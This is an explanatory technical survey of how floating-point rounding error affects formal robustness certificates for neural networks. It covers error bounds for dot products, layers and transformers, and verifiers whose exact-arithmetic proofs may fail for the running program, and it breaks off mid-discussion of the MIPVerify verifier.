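# Floating-Point Rounding and the Formal Certification of Safety-Critical Neural Networks

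## How computers round numbers, and what certifying a learned model means

Almost all computers use floating-point arithmetic to approximate calculation with real numbers. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. Because the number of digits is fixed, the computer has to round the result of almost every operation.

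A neural network is a function, computed in floating-point arithmetic, with many numerical parameters that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers want more than test results before they put a network in an aircraft or a car, and they can add a mathematical proof that it behaves acceptably for every input in some range. Most of these proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, whereas the deployed program rounds. The difference is usually tiny, but it may still limit what anyone can certify about a learned component, so engineers need to know when they can ignore it.

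### How a machine stores a number

A binary floating-point number has the value (−1)^s × m × 2^e, where the sign s is 0 or 1, the exponent e is a whole number and the significand m carries the significant digits. Most processors follow the layout in the *Standard for Floating-Point Arithmetic*, or IEEE 754 (IEEE, 2019), which has one bit for the sign, a field for the exponent and a field for the digits. The significand of an ordinary number always begins with a 1, so the format omits that digit and uses the freed bit for another one. For example, 6.5 in binary is 1.101 × 2^2. In the 32-bit format, its sign bit is 0, its exponent field holds 129 (the exponent 2 plus a constant 127, which keeps the field from going negative) and its last field holds 101 followed by twenty zeros.

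Three floating-point formats are common in work on neural networks. The unit roundoff u in the table is the largest relative error of one correctly rounded operation.

| Format | Exponent bits | Significant binary digits | Unit roundoff u | Smallest normal number | Largest finite number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 5 | 11 | 2^-11 ≈ 4.9 × 10^-4 | 6.1 × 10^-5 | 65,504 |
| float32 | 8 | 24 | 2^-24 ≈ 6.0 × 10^-8 | 1.2 × 10^-38 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
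| float64 | 11 | 53 | 2^-53 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-16 | 2.2 × 10^-308 | 1.8 × 10^308 |

That is roughly three, seven and sixteen decimal digits. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that float32 is the usual default in PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common programming libraries for neural networks. The standard has included float16 since 2008, but only for storing numbers. Higham (2020) points out in *What Is IEEE Standard Arithmetic* that programs widely compute in it anyway.

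### Rounding to nearest, and where its guarantee stops

Floating-point numbers are not evenly spaced. *Floating-point arithmetic*, a survey by Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), illustrates this with a toy format that has three significant binary digits. From 1 to 2, the numbers are 0.25 apart. The gaps double to 0.5 between 2 and 4, and double again to 1 between 4 and 8. The exact sum of 2.5 and 1.75 is 4.25, which is not in this format, so rounding to nearest, the default rule, gives 4. When the exact result is midway between two neighbours, it is rounded to the one whose last binary digit is even, so 4.5 also becomes 4. This tie rule avoids a steady bias upwards or downwards, which matters in long sums.

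IEEE requires addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root to return what an exact computation followed by a single rounding would return. A bound on the error follows directly. Between 2^e and 2^(e+1), a format with p significant digits has numbers 2^(e−p+1) apart. The nearest one is at most half a gap away, which is 2^(e−p), and the exact result is itself at least 2^e, so the relative error is at most 2^-p. That is the unit roundoff. Numerical analysts write the result as

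fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

where ∘ stands for any of the four basic operations and fl(x ∘ y) for what the machine returns.

The bound covers the error from one operation, not errors that its inputs already carry. Boldo and colleagues warn that when a machine subtracts two nearby numbers, the relative error of the difference can be far larger than that of either number, even if the subtraction involves no rounding. Errors also don't reliably cancel. The decimal 0.1 has no finite binary expansion, so every machine that uses these formats stores a slightly wrong value for it. In *Towards an industrial use of FLUCTUAT on safety-critical avionics software*, a paper from Airbus and the French research centre CEA, Delmas, Goubault and colleagues add 0.1 to a float32 variable almost 20,000 times. The total ends up about 0.03 per cent away from 2,000, because for long stretches every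 addition rounds in the same direction.

The guarantee also fails at the edges of the format's range. A result that is too large for the format overflows. In float16, 300 × 300 overflows because 90,000 exceeds the largest finite value, 65,504, and the machine returns infinity. If a later step subtracts infinity from infinity, the result is NaN ("not a number"), a special value that normally passes into every calculation that uses it.

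At the other end of the range, subnormal numbers fill the gap between zero and the smallest normal number. They all share the lowest exponent, and their significands begin with zeros, so they have fewer significant digits the closer they are to zero. A product that falls in this range can lose most of its relative accuracy, but its absolute error is still at most half the smallest subnormal number, or 2^-150 in float32. Sums and differences in the subnormal range are exact. Murray notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) that some runtimes return zero instead of subnormal numbers.

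### Why the order of additions matters

For real numbers, (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), but rounding can make the two differ. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which, evaluated from left to right, is 0 in float32 and 1 in float64. Just above 2^24, float32 numbers are 2 apart, so 2^24 + 1 falls midway between two of them. The tie rule rounds it down to 2^24, and the subtraction leaves 0. If the program computes 2^24 − 2^24 first and then adds 1, float32 also gives 1.

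With more digits, the same thing still happens, but at larger numbers. In float64 it happens at 2^53, and in float16 it happens at much smaller numbers. *Hawkeye*, a 2026 paper on reproducing the arithmetic of graphics processors, uses the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1 to show that different evaluation orders round at different intermediate steps. Near 65,504, the gaps between float16 numbers are 32 wide, so the 1 is lost to rounding if it is added before the two large numbers cancel.

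Each addition in these examples returns the correctly rounded result, as the standard requires, but the result of a whole sum still depends on the order of the additions. A programmer can choose the order by hand for a sum of three terms. Neural networks add hundreds or thousands of terms at a time, and the order often depends on the software library and the processor.

### What one layer computes

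A network passes its input through a series of layers. In Murray's notation, a layer takes a list of numbers z, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the bias) and applies an activation function φ to each entry:

a = Wz + b, then output = φ(a).

The i-th entry of a is W_i1 z_1 + W_i2 z_2 + … + W_in z_n + b_i. Computing it from n inputs takes n multiplications and n additions, counting the bias. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs therefore takes a million multiplications and a million additions, but only 1,000 evaluations of φ. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so it causes no rounding. Evaluating smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent does cause rounding, but accounts for a small share of the operations.

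Almost all the rounding in a network of this kind therefore occurs in long sums of products, for which numerical analysts have had worst-case bounds for decades. Some processors merge a multiplication and the following addition into one instruction, the fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. This usually improves accuracy a little, but it also means that two machines that follow the standard can execute the same formula and return different last digits.

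### What a verifier proves

Testing runs a network on chosen inputs, while formal verification is meant to cover all inputs in a region at once. Testing can also cover every input when the problem is very small. A function of a single float32 variable has about four billion possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. But a network that takes even a small image has hundreds of input variables, which is too many for exhaustive testing.

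A verifier is a program that takes a network f and a property and tries to prove that f has the property. Manino and colleagues give the usual form of the property, which is that the output f(x) lies in a set D_out whenever the input x lies in a set D_in. The best-studied case is robustness. A classifier computes one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score. It is robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if every input within ε of x receives the same class as x. For an image classifier, this means that no change to the pixels of size at most ε can alter the class.

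One way to prove robustness is to bound the margin, the gap between the score of the chosen class and the score of a competitor. Suppose the margin at x is 0.7, and a bound on the network's sensitivity (a Lipschitz constant) guarantees that the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of distance in the input. Within a distance of 0.3 from x, the margin can fall by at most 0.6, so it stays at 0.1 or above and the competitor cannot overtake the chosen class. The verifier repeats the check for each competing class. If all the checks pass, it issues a certificate, a statement that the property holds for every input in the region.

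Szász and colleagues describe the possible outputs of a verifier as true, false and unknown. A verifier is sound if it never outputs true for a property that fails, and complete if it outputs true for every property that holds. For common network types the decision problem is NP-complete, and in practice the running time of known methods that are both sound and complete can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) observe in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that designers who have to choose usually keep soundness. An unsound verifier can approve a dangerous network, which is worse than the extra work created when an incomplete verifier sometimes fails to confirm a safe one.

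Soundness, however, is always relative to a description of the network, nearly always the formula over real numbers. Meng and colleagues surveyed 39 works on robustness verification and could name only three papers that accounted for floating-point arithmetic. Some later tools account for it, but often only to guard against rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations. In those cases the certificate still applies to the exact function, and researchers have since constructed examples where the running program violates the certified property.

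### Two meanings of "certified"

"Certification" also has an older meaning in engineering. Before an aircraft carries passengers, an authority has to approve it, and the applicant has to show that its software meets a recognised standard. The flight-control programs that Delmas and colleagues analyse fall under the aviation software standard DO-178B. Here, "certificate" means the output of a verifier, and "certification approval" means the decision of an authority.

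A mathematical certificate and an authority's approval do not imply each other. A certificate covers one property of one mathematical object. An authority also has to consider whether that was the right property to prove, whether the sensors deliver inputs inside the region the certificate covers, and whether the compiled program matches the design. A certificate can be part of the evidence for approval, but its value as evidence depends on how well it describes the system used in flight.

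Aviation engineers faced this problem long before anyone proposed neural networks for the cockpit. Control theory works with ideal real numbers, so Delmas and colleagues say that even if an algorithm is correct in real arithmetic, its developers have to prove that finite precision has a negligible effect on the system. They propose that "negligible" should mean small compared with the imprecision of the computer's inputs and outputs.

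### From the exact function to the running program

Manino and colleagues write f for the function on real numbers and f̂ for the function that the program computes on floating-point numbers. A theorem that is true of f can be false of f̂. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases over the real numbers. In float32, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but only 0.93749994 at about 15.0000029, three float32 numbers higher. At that second input, the sum 1 + |x| falls midway between two float32 numbers, the tie rule rounds it up, and the larger denominator makes the quotient smaller.

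More generally, an exact-arithmetic proof establishes a property of f on some region, but the aircraft or car executes f̂, a different function. The proof carries over to f̂ only with the further premise that the deviation, the distance between the outputs of f̂ and f, has a known bound for every input in the region, and that this bound is too small to undo the property.

In the robustness example, the proof left a margin of at least 0.1. If rounding moves each score by at most 0.001, the margin in the running program is at least 0.098, and the certificate holds for the program too. If rounding could move each score by 0.06, the two errors together could exceed the 0.1 margin, and the certificate would not guarantee that the program is robust. The inputs are less of a problem, because the program can only receive inputs that its format can represent, and a proof for all real inputs in the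 region already includes those.

Many networks that tolerate visible noise in an image probably also tolerate float32 rounding, which introduces errors in about the seventh digit. Tolerance of noise does not guarantee this, however, because noise changes the input, while rounding introduces errors inside the computation. Delmas and colleagues make this point about robust control theory, whose methods allow for disturbed signals and uncertain parameters but not for errors that arise at every step of the calculation. A proof of robustness likewise limits how much a change in x can change f(x), but not the distance between f(x) and f̂(x).

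One way to close the gap is to bound the deviation and subtract the bound from the margin. The other is to prove the property of f̂ directly, rounding included, which removes the need for the extra premise but makes the proof harder. Both require a precise definition of f̂. Szász and colleagues treat the deployed network as a function of both its weights and its environment, which consists of the number format, the hardware, the software optimisations and the order of operations. If that order varies between runs, a single input can produce several outputs, and a proof about the deployed network has to cover them all.

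## How large the rounding error of additions and multiplications can be

To bound a network's deviation, analysts start with a single neuron, which produces one entry of a layer's output. They bound the error in its sum of products, apply that bound to every row of the weight matrix to cover the layer, and chain the layer bounds to cover the network. They mostly derive these bounds by hand. Kellison (2025), in *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis*, reports that automatic tools tend to overestimate rounding errors and struggle with programs of more than a few hundred floating-point operations. A single layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs takes about 8,000 operations.

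### The error of a sum of products

In the standard model, each addition or multiplication contributes a factor (1 + δ), with |δ| at most u. Take a neuron with three inputs and no bias. The machine forms three products and adds them from left to right, which makes five roundings:

((w_1 x_1 (1 + δ_1) + w_2 x_2 (1 + δ_2))(1 + δ_3) + w_3 x_3 (1 + δ_4))(1 + δ_5).

Multiplying out the brackets shows how many roundings affect each product. The product w_1 x_1 carries three factors of the form (1 + δ), one from its own multiplication and two from the additions that follow. So does w_2 x_2, while w_3 x_3 joins the sum late and carries only two. With n inputs there are n multiplications and n − 1 additions, so no product carries more than n factors. Multiplied together, n such factors lie between (1 − u)^n and (1 + u)^n, and therefore differ from 1 by at most

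g_n = (1 + u)^n − 1.

Adding up the possible errors of all the products gives the dot-product bound:

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ g_n × (|w_1 x_1| + |w_2 x_2| + … + |w_n x_n|).

When nu is well below 1, g_n is roughly nu. Many analyses use the slightly larger expression nu / (1 − nu), which is valid only when nu is below 1. Murray keeps the exact form because it holds for every n.

The bound holds for any order of summation, because no product can pass through more than n − 1 additions. It also holds for fused multiply-adds, since a chain of n of them rounds each product at most n times. A program that fixes a favourable order can have a smaller bound. If it adds 512 products in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, each product passes through only nine additions, and g_10 replaces g_512.

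The bound holds only if no intermediate result overflows. Products that fall into the subnormal range add a small absolute error. In Murray's full version of the bound, this error is about n × 2^-150 in float32, which is negligible. In float16, it is roughly 2 × 10^-5 for 512 inputs.

The size of nu depends heavily on the format:

| Number of inputs n | nu in float16 | nu in float32 | nu in float64 |
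|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.031 | 3.8 × 10^-6 | 7.1 × 10^-15 |
| 512 | 0.25 | 3.1 × 10^-5 | 5.7 × 10^-14 |
| 3,072 | 1.5 | 1.8 × 10^-4 | 3.4 × 10^-13 |

The last row is the input size of CIFAR-10, a standard test set of colour photographs with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel. In float16 the bound is useless at this size. With nu = 1.5, g_n is about 3.5, so the bound allows an error about 3.5 times as large as the sum of all the magnitudes |w_i x_i|, while always returning zero would give an error no larger than that sum. For this reason Murray's software does not analyse any network that has a layer with nu of 1 or more.

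### What happens when terms cancel

The dot-product bound is proportional to the sum of the products' magnitudes, which can be far larger than the result. Suppose the magnitudes of 512 products add up to 100, but the positive and negative products nearly cancel, so the exact sum is 0.001. In float32 the bound allows an error of 0.003, three times the exact sum, so the computed sum might have the wrong sign.

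El Arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, measure the risk by the condition number of the sum,

κ = (|w_1 x_1| + … + |w_n x_n|) / |w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n|.

The relative error is at most κ g_n. If all the products have the same sign, κ is 1 and the relative error cannot exceed g_n. In the example κ is 100,000.

Cancellation magnifies earlier errors. With exact inputs, the single rounding in a fused multiply-add of a × b + c causes a relative error of at most u, however close a × b and −c are. But if the machine first has to convert a, b and c from a more precise format, the bound on the relative error is roughly 3u × (|a × b| + |c|) / |a × b + c|, as Bhola and Duraisamy (2024) derive in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic*. This bound grows without limit as a × b + c approaches zero.

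For a classifier, the most important cancellation is in the margin, the difference between two scores. Scores of 50.02 and 50.01 may each be accurate to six digits while their difference is accurate to only two or three. Murray points out that the machine rounds the two scores separately, so their errors need not cancel in the subtraction. A bound on the margin's error therefore has to add the errors of both scores.

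The same errors can also be described in a way that does not involve cancellation. Kellison distinguishes the forward error, the distance between the computed output and the exact one, from the backward error, the smallest change to the input that would make the exact calculation produce the computed output. If each factor (1 + δ) in a sum of products is assigned to a weight, the computed sum is the exact sum for slightly different weights, each with a relative error of at most g_n. To first order, the forward error is at most the condition number times the backward error.

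*Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) extends the backward description to whole networks. It proves that a network's computed output is the exact output of a network with slightly altered weights. In a layer with n inputs and ReLU activations, each weight changes by a relative amount of at most about nu. The layers' backward error bounds combine into a bound for the whole network because each layer's errors can be treated as changes to its own weights. Kellison warns that backward error bounds for the parts of a program generally do not combine this way.

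This result is not enough to transfer a certificate to the running program, because a certificate applies to one exact set of weights. The transfer requires a bound on the forward error. The result may still reassure an engineer who already regards the trained weights as approximate.

### If rounding errors behave like random numbers

The total rounding error in a dot product reaches its bound only if every individual error is as large as possible and all of them shift the sum in the same direction. If the errors differ in sign, they partly cancel, and the total error behaves like a random walk, which after n steps is typically about √n steps from its start.

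Beuzeville and colleagues build on a theorem by Connolly, Higham and Mary that makes this precise. It assumes that each error δ has an average of zero, and that this average stays zero whatever the earlier errors were. Under that assumption, g_n can be replaced by a factor of about

λ √n u, with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−λ²/2).

The analyst chooses λ, and a larger value makes the bound more likely to hold but weaker. With λ = 5, the chance that the bound fails for one product's accumulated error is below 1 in 100,000. For 3,072 inputs in float16, the factor then falls from 3.5 to about 0.15, which is small enough for the bound to be useful.

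Much of the gain disappears when the bound has to hold for a whole network, because the chances of failure add up over all the weights. The larger of the two networks that Beuzeville and colleagues trained has 897,000 weights. Keeping the total chance of failure near one in a million requires a λ of about 7.5. In a layer with 500 inputs, the probabilistic bound is then only three times smaller than the worst-case bound, instead of the √500 ≈ 22 times it would be without the factor λ. Beuzeville and colleagues use λ = 1 in their plots, for which the formula gives a negative probability and therefore no guarantee, so their probabilistic curves are best read as estimates of typical errors.

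A more basic difficulty is that the errors are assumed to be random, but rounding to nearest is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same errors. A random-walk estimate would have greatly underestimated the error in the repeated additions of 0.1 by Delmas and colleagues. The assumption holds for stochastic rounding, in which the machine rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average error zero. Most programs do not round this way, and a program that did could return different outputs for the same input.

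Bhola and Duraisamy make the stronger assumption that the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −u and u. When they multiplied random matrices, their probabilistic bounds were nearly ten times tighter than the worst-case ones. Random matrices are a favourable test, however, because an attacker would not choose inputs at random. A certificate has to hold for every input in its region, so a sound verifier needs the worst-case bound.

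The estimate shrinks further if the weights themselves look like random numbers with an average of zero. A result by Higham and Mary then replaces √n with a constant, so the backward error no longer depends on the width of the layer. Beuzeville and colleagues argue that the weights of many large trained networks fit this description, and they estimate the constant at about 2.5. Their calculation assumes that no normally distributed weight is more than two standard deviations from zero, but about one in twenty is, so 2.5 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

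### From one layer to the next

After the first layer, the inputs of each layer already contain errors. Suppose the exact values entering a layer are z and the program has z + d. By the dot-product bound, the program's multiplication by the weight matrix W amounts to an exact multiplication by a slightly different matrix W + ΔW, in which no entry is off by more than a relative error of g_n. The result is

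(W + ΔW)(z + d) = Wz + Wd + ΔW(z + d).

The term Wz is the value the program should have computed, Wd is the old error after passing through the layer, and ΔW(z + d) is the new error from the layer's own arithmetic.

Murray measures vectors by their norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Bounding the new error also requires the spectral norm of |W|, which is W with its minus signs removed, because rounding errors depend on the magnitudes of the products and do not shrink when the products cancel. This norm is never smaller than ‖W‖, and for an n × n matrix it can be up to √n times as large.

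Let r_l be an upper bound on the norm of the exact values after layer l, and D_l an upper bound on the norm of their error. For a network without biases,

D_l = α_l D_(l−1) + β_l,

where α_l = ‖W_l‖ + g_n ‖|W_l|‖ and β_l = g_n ‖|W_l|‖ r_(l−1).

The coefficient α_l bounds how much the layer can amplify the error from earlier layers. In float32 it is almost exactly the spectral norm, because g_n is so small. β_l bounds the rounding error that the layer itself adds, which grows with the size of the numbers it processes. The recursion starts with D_0 = 0 because the program's format can represent the input exactly. Biases add one more rounding per neuron and a term u‖b‖. ReLU needs no separate factor because it never increases the distance between two vectors.

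One example is a float32 network with three layers of width 64, no biases, and ReLU or no activation after each layer. Every weight matrix has spectral norm 2 and absolute-value norm 8, and the input has norm 1. For this network, g_64 is about 3.81 × 10^-6, and g_64 × 8 is about 3.05 × 10^-5.

| Layer | Bound on norm entering | Inherited error after the layer | Fresh error | Total D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
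| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.05 × 10^-5 | 3.05 × 10^-5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.10 × 10^-5 | 6.10 × 10^-5 | 1.22 × 10^-4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.44 × 10^-4 | 1.22 × 10^-4 | 3.66 × 10^-4 |

The output deviates by at most about 3.7 × 10^-4, while the exact output has a norm of at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Whether this deviation matters depends on the margin it is compared with.

The error, as a fraction of the bound on the output, grows only in proportion to depth. Each layer adds g_64 times the ratio between the two norms, which is 4 here, so three layers add about 4.6 × 10^-5. The true output may be much smaller than the bound of 8, though. Murray notes that these layer-by-layer norm bounds are typically far above the values that occur in a real network, and the error bounds grow with them.

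The same network deviates by at most 7 × 10^-13 in float64. In float16 the bound is about 3.4. Here g_64 × 8 is about 0.25, so the correction in α_l is no longer negligible, and each layer can multiply the incoming error by 2.25 instead of 2. Since the output is at most 8, an error bound of 3.4 lets us prove little about the program.

The bound on the rounding error also grows with the norm of the input, because both the fresh error and the bound on the exact values scale with it. In Murray's experiments, the norm was around 29 for CIFAR-10 photographs and around 11 for the handwritten characters of the EMNIST test set. An image with many bright pixels therefore has a larger bound than the example suggests, even with the same weights.

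El Arar and colleagues use a different recursion, which tracks each neuron's relative error separately. At each layer, they take the largest relative error from the previous layer, add the error of the new multiplication, and multiply the total by two condition numbers, one for the neuron's sum and one for its activation function. This identifies the neurons most sensitive to rounding, which a single norm cannot do. But relative errors become very large for neurons whose exact value is near zero, even when the absolute error is harmless.

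### Activation functions and normalisation

Like ReLU, the absolute value adds no rounding error because it returns only numbers that the format can represent. The same is true of "hard" versions of tanh, which replace values above 1 with 1 and values below −1 with −1.

Unlike sums and products of floating-point numbers, exponentials and hyperbolic tangents almost never have a finite binary expansion, so the machine has to approximate them. Mathematical libraries often do this with polynomials, and Kellison notes that the accuracy depends strongly on how the library evaluates the polynomial. IEEE's requirement of correct rounding for basic arithmetic does not cover these functions, so Beuzeville and colleagues allow a relative error of ℓu, where the constant ℓ depends on the function and the software. For tanh in their set-up, they found ℓ = 2.

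This kind of rounding adds a term to the recursion that is at most about ℓu times the norm of the layer's output. If the first layer of the example used tanh with ℓ = 2, the extra error would be about 2.4 × 10^-7, less than one per cent of the fresh error from the multiplication.

For large inputs, the forward error of tanh is small, but its backward error can be very large or undefined. The exact value of tanh(10) is about 4 × 10^-9 below 1, and float32 rounds it to 1, which is a forward error smaller than u. But tanh never reaches 1, so no input would produce the computed output exactly, and the backward error is undefined. Beuzeville and colleagues find very large backward errors where tanh flattens out, and recommend higher precision there. In the forward analysis by El Arar and colleagues, tanh is least sensitive where it is flat, because it reduces the error from the sum. A certificate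 depends on the forward error, so these saturated neurons are not a concern.

Many modern networks also normalise values between layers. Root-mean-square normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its length, which requires squaring every entry, adding the squares, taking a square root and dividing. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the relative error by about (3.5 + d/2)u for a vector with d entries. The squares are all positive, so they cannot cancel, and the square root halves the relative error of their sum. Layer normalisation, an older variant, first subtracts the average of the entries. This subtraction can cause cancellation, and its effect depends on how the small entries compare with any very large one.

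Even exact normalisation can magnify existing errors, because dividing a short vector by its length enlarges its errors along with its entries.

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. An absolute error of 0.01 in a score becomes a relative error of about one per cent in its exponential, so large scores need more accurate arithmetic than small ones. The exponential of 89 is already too large for float32, so programs avoid overflow by first subtracting the largest score from every score, which leaves the exact result unchanged. Budzinskiy and colleagues show that this subtraction makes the calculation at most four times as sensitive to errors in its inputs.

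### Experiments on small networks

Beuzeville and colleagues compared their bounds with measured errors by running networks in float32 and treating a float64 run as exact. They began with single tanh layers filled with random numbers. The backward error followed the √n estimate almost perfectly when all the numbers were positive. The error was smaller when the numbers were centred on zero, and the estimate that does not depend on n fitted better.

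With numbers centred on zero, by contrast, the forward error grew as the layers became wider, because positive and negative products cancelled more completely and the condition number rose at least in proportion to √n. The weights that give the smallest backward errors can therefore also give the largest relative errors in the outputs.

They then trained two classifiers on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and measured the error on ten test images at each stage of training. One network was fully connected and the other began with convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights across the whole picture. Both classified about 90 per cent of test images correctly. For both networks, the worst-case bound was well above the measured error, and the √n estimate was also too high. The convolutional network's backward error was about ten times smaller, but its forward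 error was of the same order, so it was about ten times more sensitive to small changes.

The tests used a first-order approximation of the backward error because the group could not compute it exactly. The group also wrote the multiplication as a plain loop to match the theory. They expect their bounds to overestimate the error by more for libraries that add in blocks, which errs on the safe side. Ten images per stage are too few to reveal rare inputs with unusually strong cancellation.

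### Low-precision formats

The gap between the worst case and practice is widest in very short formats. El Arar and colleagues tested FP8, an 8-bit format with four significant binary digits and therefore a unit roundoff u of 1/16. For their layers with n = 784 inputs, the product nu is 49, so no worst-case bound of this kind can be informative. But networks that add up products in this format can still classify images, though less accurately than in float16.

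Their method uses the condition numbers to decide which neurons need higher precision. The program first computes a whole layer in FP8 and uses the result to estimate how sensitive each neuron is. It then recomputes the sensitive ones in float16. The group simulated this for networks with three, five and eight layers on Fashion MNIST and MNIST's handwritten digits, using 10,000 test images from each dataset.

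With ReLU, the program never had to recompute more than about a quarter of the sums, and with a strict enough threshold it matched the accuracy of float16 throughout. This worked because between 77 and 90 per cent of the sums were negative. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, which removes their rounding errors unless an error is large enough to change the sign. Tanh does not zero negative sums, and recomputing about 30 per cent of the sums gave better accuracy than FP8 but did not match float16. The group estimates that this would take 20 per cent less time than float16 if FP8 arithmetic is twice as fast.

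Test-set accuracy is a weak guide to how far scores deviate, because it counts correctly classified images, and a score can change a lot without changing the class. The method also uses FP8 results to decide which FP8 results to trust, and the group found that it misjudged a few neurons. This may be acceptable for saving energy in a phone, but it provides no guarantee for any particular input.

A more reliable remedy is to keep the inputs in a short format and compute the sum in a longer one. Two float16 numbers have 11 significant binary digits each, so their product has at most 22 and fits exactly into float32. Only the additions then cause rounding. Budzinskiy and colleagues put the resulting error factor at roughly 2u for the short format, from converting the weights and inputs, plus nu for the long format, from the additions. For 3,072 inputs this gives about 0.001 + 0.0002, less than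 a thousandth of the 1.5 for a sum entirely in float16.

The improvement depends on where the processor stores the running total. Bhola and Duraisamy analyse units that round their output back to a shorter format after each step. A program that uses such a unit for every addition again accumulates up to n short-format rounding errors. "Runs in float16" is therefore too vague a description for an error analysis, because the analyst must know the formats of the inputs and the running total, and when the processor converts between them.

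### Transformers

Large language models use transformers, networks that process a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). A transformer consists of many blocks, each of which normalises the vectors it receives, computes a correction from the normalised vectors and adds it to the original ones. The running total is called the residual stream.

Budzinskiy and colleagues derive a recursion of the same form as Murray's: the rounding error after a block is at most the error before it times a factor, plus new rounding error. The factor is always greater than 1 because the block adds its correction to the old vectors, whose error stays in the total. The earlier error also passes through the correction, and this contribution grows with the block's weights and shrinks as the residual stream grows, because normalisation divides by the length of the vectors.

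Depth is therefore more of a problem here. If the residual stream does not grow from block to block, the bound rises exponentially with the number of blocks. If the stream grows with the square root of depth, as is typical early in training, the bound rises more slowly than exponentially. If the stream grows in proportion to depth, the bound rises only polynomially.

Attention, the part of a block that lets tokens exchange information, multiplies together vectors that are all computed from the input. The bound on its sensitivity therefore contains the square of the input's size, whereas the factor α_l in a ReLU network depends only on the weights and the format. Normalisation before each block keeps that size within a fixed limit. Attention also sums over all earlier tokens, but long texts need not make it inaccurate. In trained models, softmax usually gives nearly all the weight to a few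 tokens, and most of the remaining terms are so small that rounding removes them from the sum. The effective number of terms is therefore much lower than the length of the text.

To test the theory, the group ran GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with both trained and random weights. They compared float32 and float64 versions on 100 texts of 1,024 tokens. The factors in the recursion were so large that the group calls the worst-case bound "practically vacuous". The part of those factors that comes from the weights was 30 to 100 times larger in the trained model than in the random one.

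The measured errors grew much more slowly than the bound. With random weights, the error grew less than exponentially with depth, as predicted, but more slowly than the theory predicts. In the trained model, it grew exponentially, though slowly, whereas the theory predicts polynomial growth. The group suspects this is because real weights vary from block to block, while the theory treats all blocks as identical.

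The results did support one prediction of the theory, namely that multiplying the last weight matrices of every block by the same number leaves the relative error unchanged, as long as the residual stream keeps growing in the same way. In the random model, the relative error stayed the same. In the trained model, it changed only when the multiplier rose from 2 to 5, and the growth of the stream also changed then.

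The analysis can thus show which design choices make rounding worse, but it cannot give a usable limit on the error of a particular transformer, even in float32. It also leaves out overflow and assumes correctly rounded exponentials, which many libraries do not guarantee. The measurements indicate typical errors on ordinary text, but they cover only 100 texts, and the error on another text could be much larger.

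## Where exact-arithmetic proofs fail for the running program

A certificate is false if rounding changes the chosen class anywhere in the certified region. We cannot determine from worst-case bounds whether this happens, because actual rounding errors are usually much smaller. Since 2020, researchers have therefore searched for inputs where the running program's output violates a certificate, and they have found them for several kinds of verifier, including one whose code has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

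### Two places where rounding enters

Most verifiers themselves compute with floating-point numbers. Murray therefore distinguishes rounding in the verifier's own computation from rounding in the network's execution.

Suppose the margin at an input is 1 and its Lipschitz constant is 3. The exact proof then covers all inputs less than 1/3 away. If the verifier divides 1 by 3 in float32, it gets about 0.33333334, which is slightly too large. Its certificate therefore includes a shell of inputs about 10^-8 thick that the proof does not cover. This would be an error even if the network ran in exact arithmetic.

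Suppose the verifier computes the radius exactly, but the network runs in float32. At an input just inside the radius, the exact margin may be only 10^-9. A rounding error of 10^-7 in one score can then change the class.

A verifier can avoid its own rounding errors by calculating with fractions of whole numbers, which computers can store at any length. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes using these fractions only for the final check. A fast solver uses floating-point arithmetic to search for a proof, then outputs a list of fractions as evidence. For example, the fractions can be multipliers for a set of linear inequalities that any input in the region would have to satisfy to violate the property. If the weighted sum of the inequalities is impossible, such as 0 ≤ −1, no such input exists. A small checker repeats the sum in exact fractions,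 so nobody has to trust the solver.

Checking proofs in exact arithmetic is not yet routine. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the verifier Marabou produces proofs of its results, but its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Checkers that use exact arithmetic are slower.

A verifier that uses exact arithmetic gives reliable results about the function f, but the deployed program computes f̂. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, point out that an exact solver's results hold only for an exact implementation of the network. They knew of no deep-learning library that provided one.

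### Borderline images and complete verifiers

Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory, so it should either prove robustness or return a counterexample. It turns the network into a set of linear constraints in which some variables are 0 or 1 depending on whether a ReLU is active. The commercial solver Gurobi then uses float64 arithmetic to search for the smallest margin in the region. If that margin is positive, MIPVerify issues a certificate.

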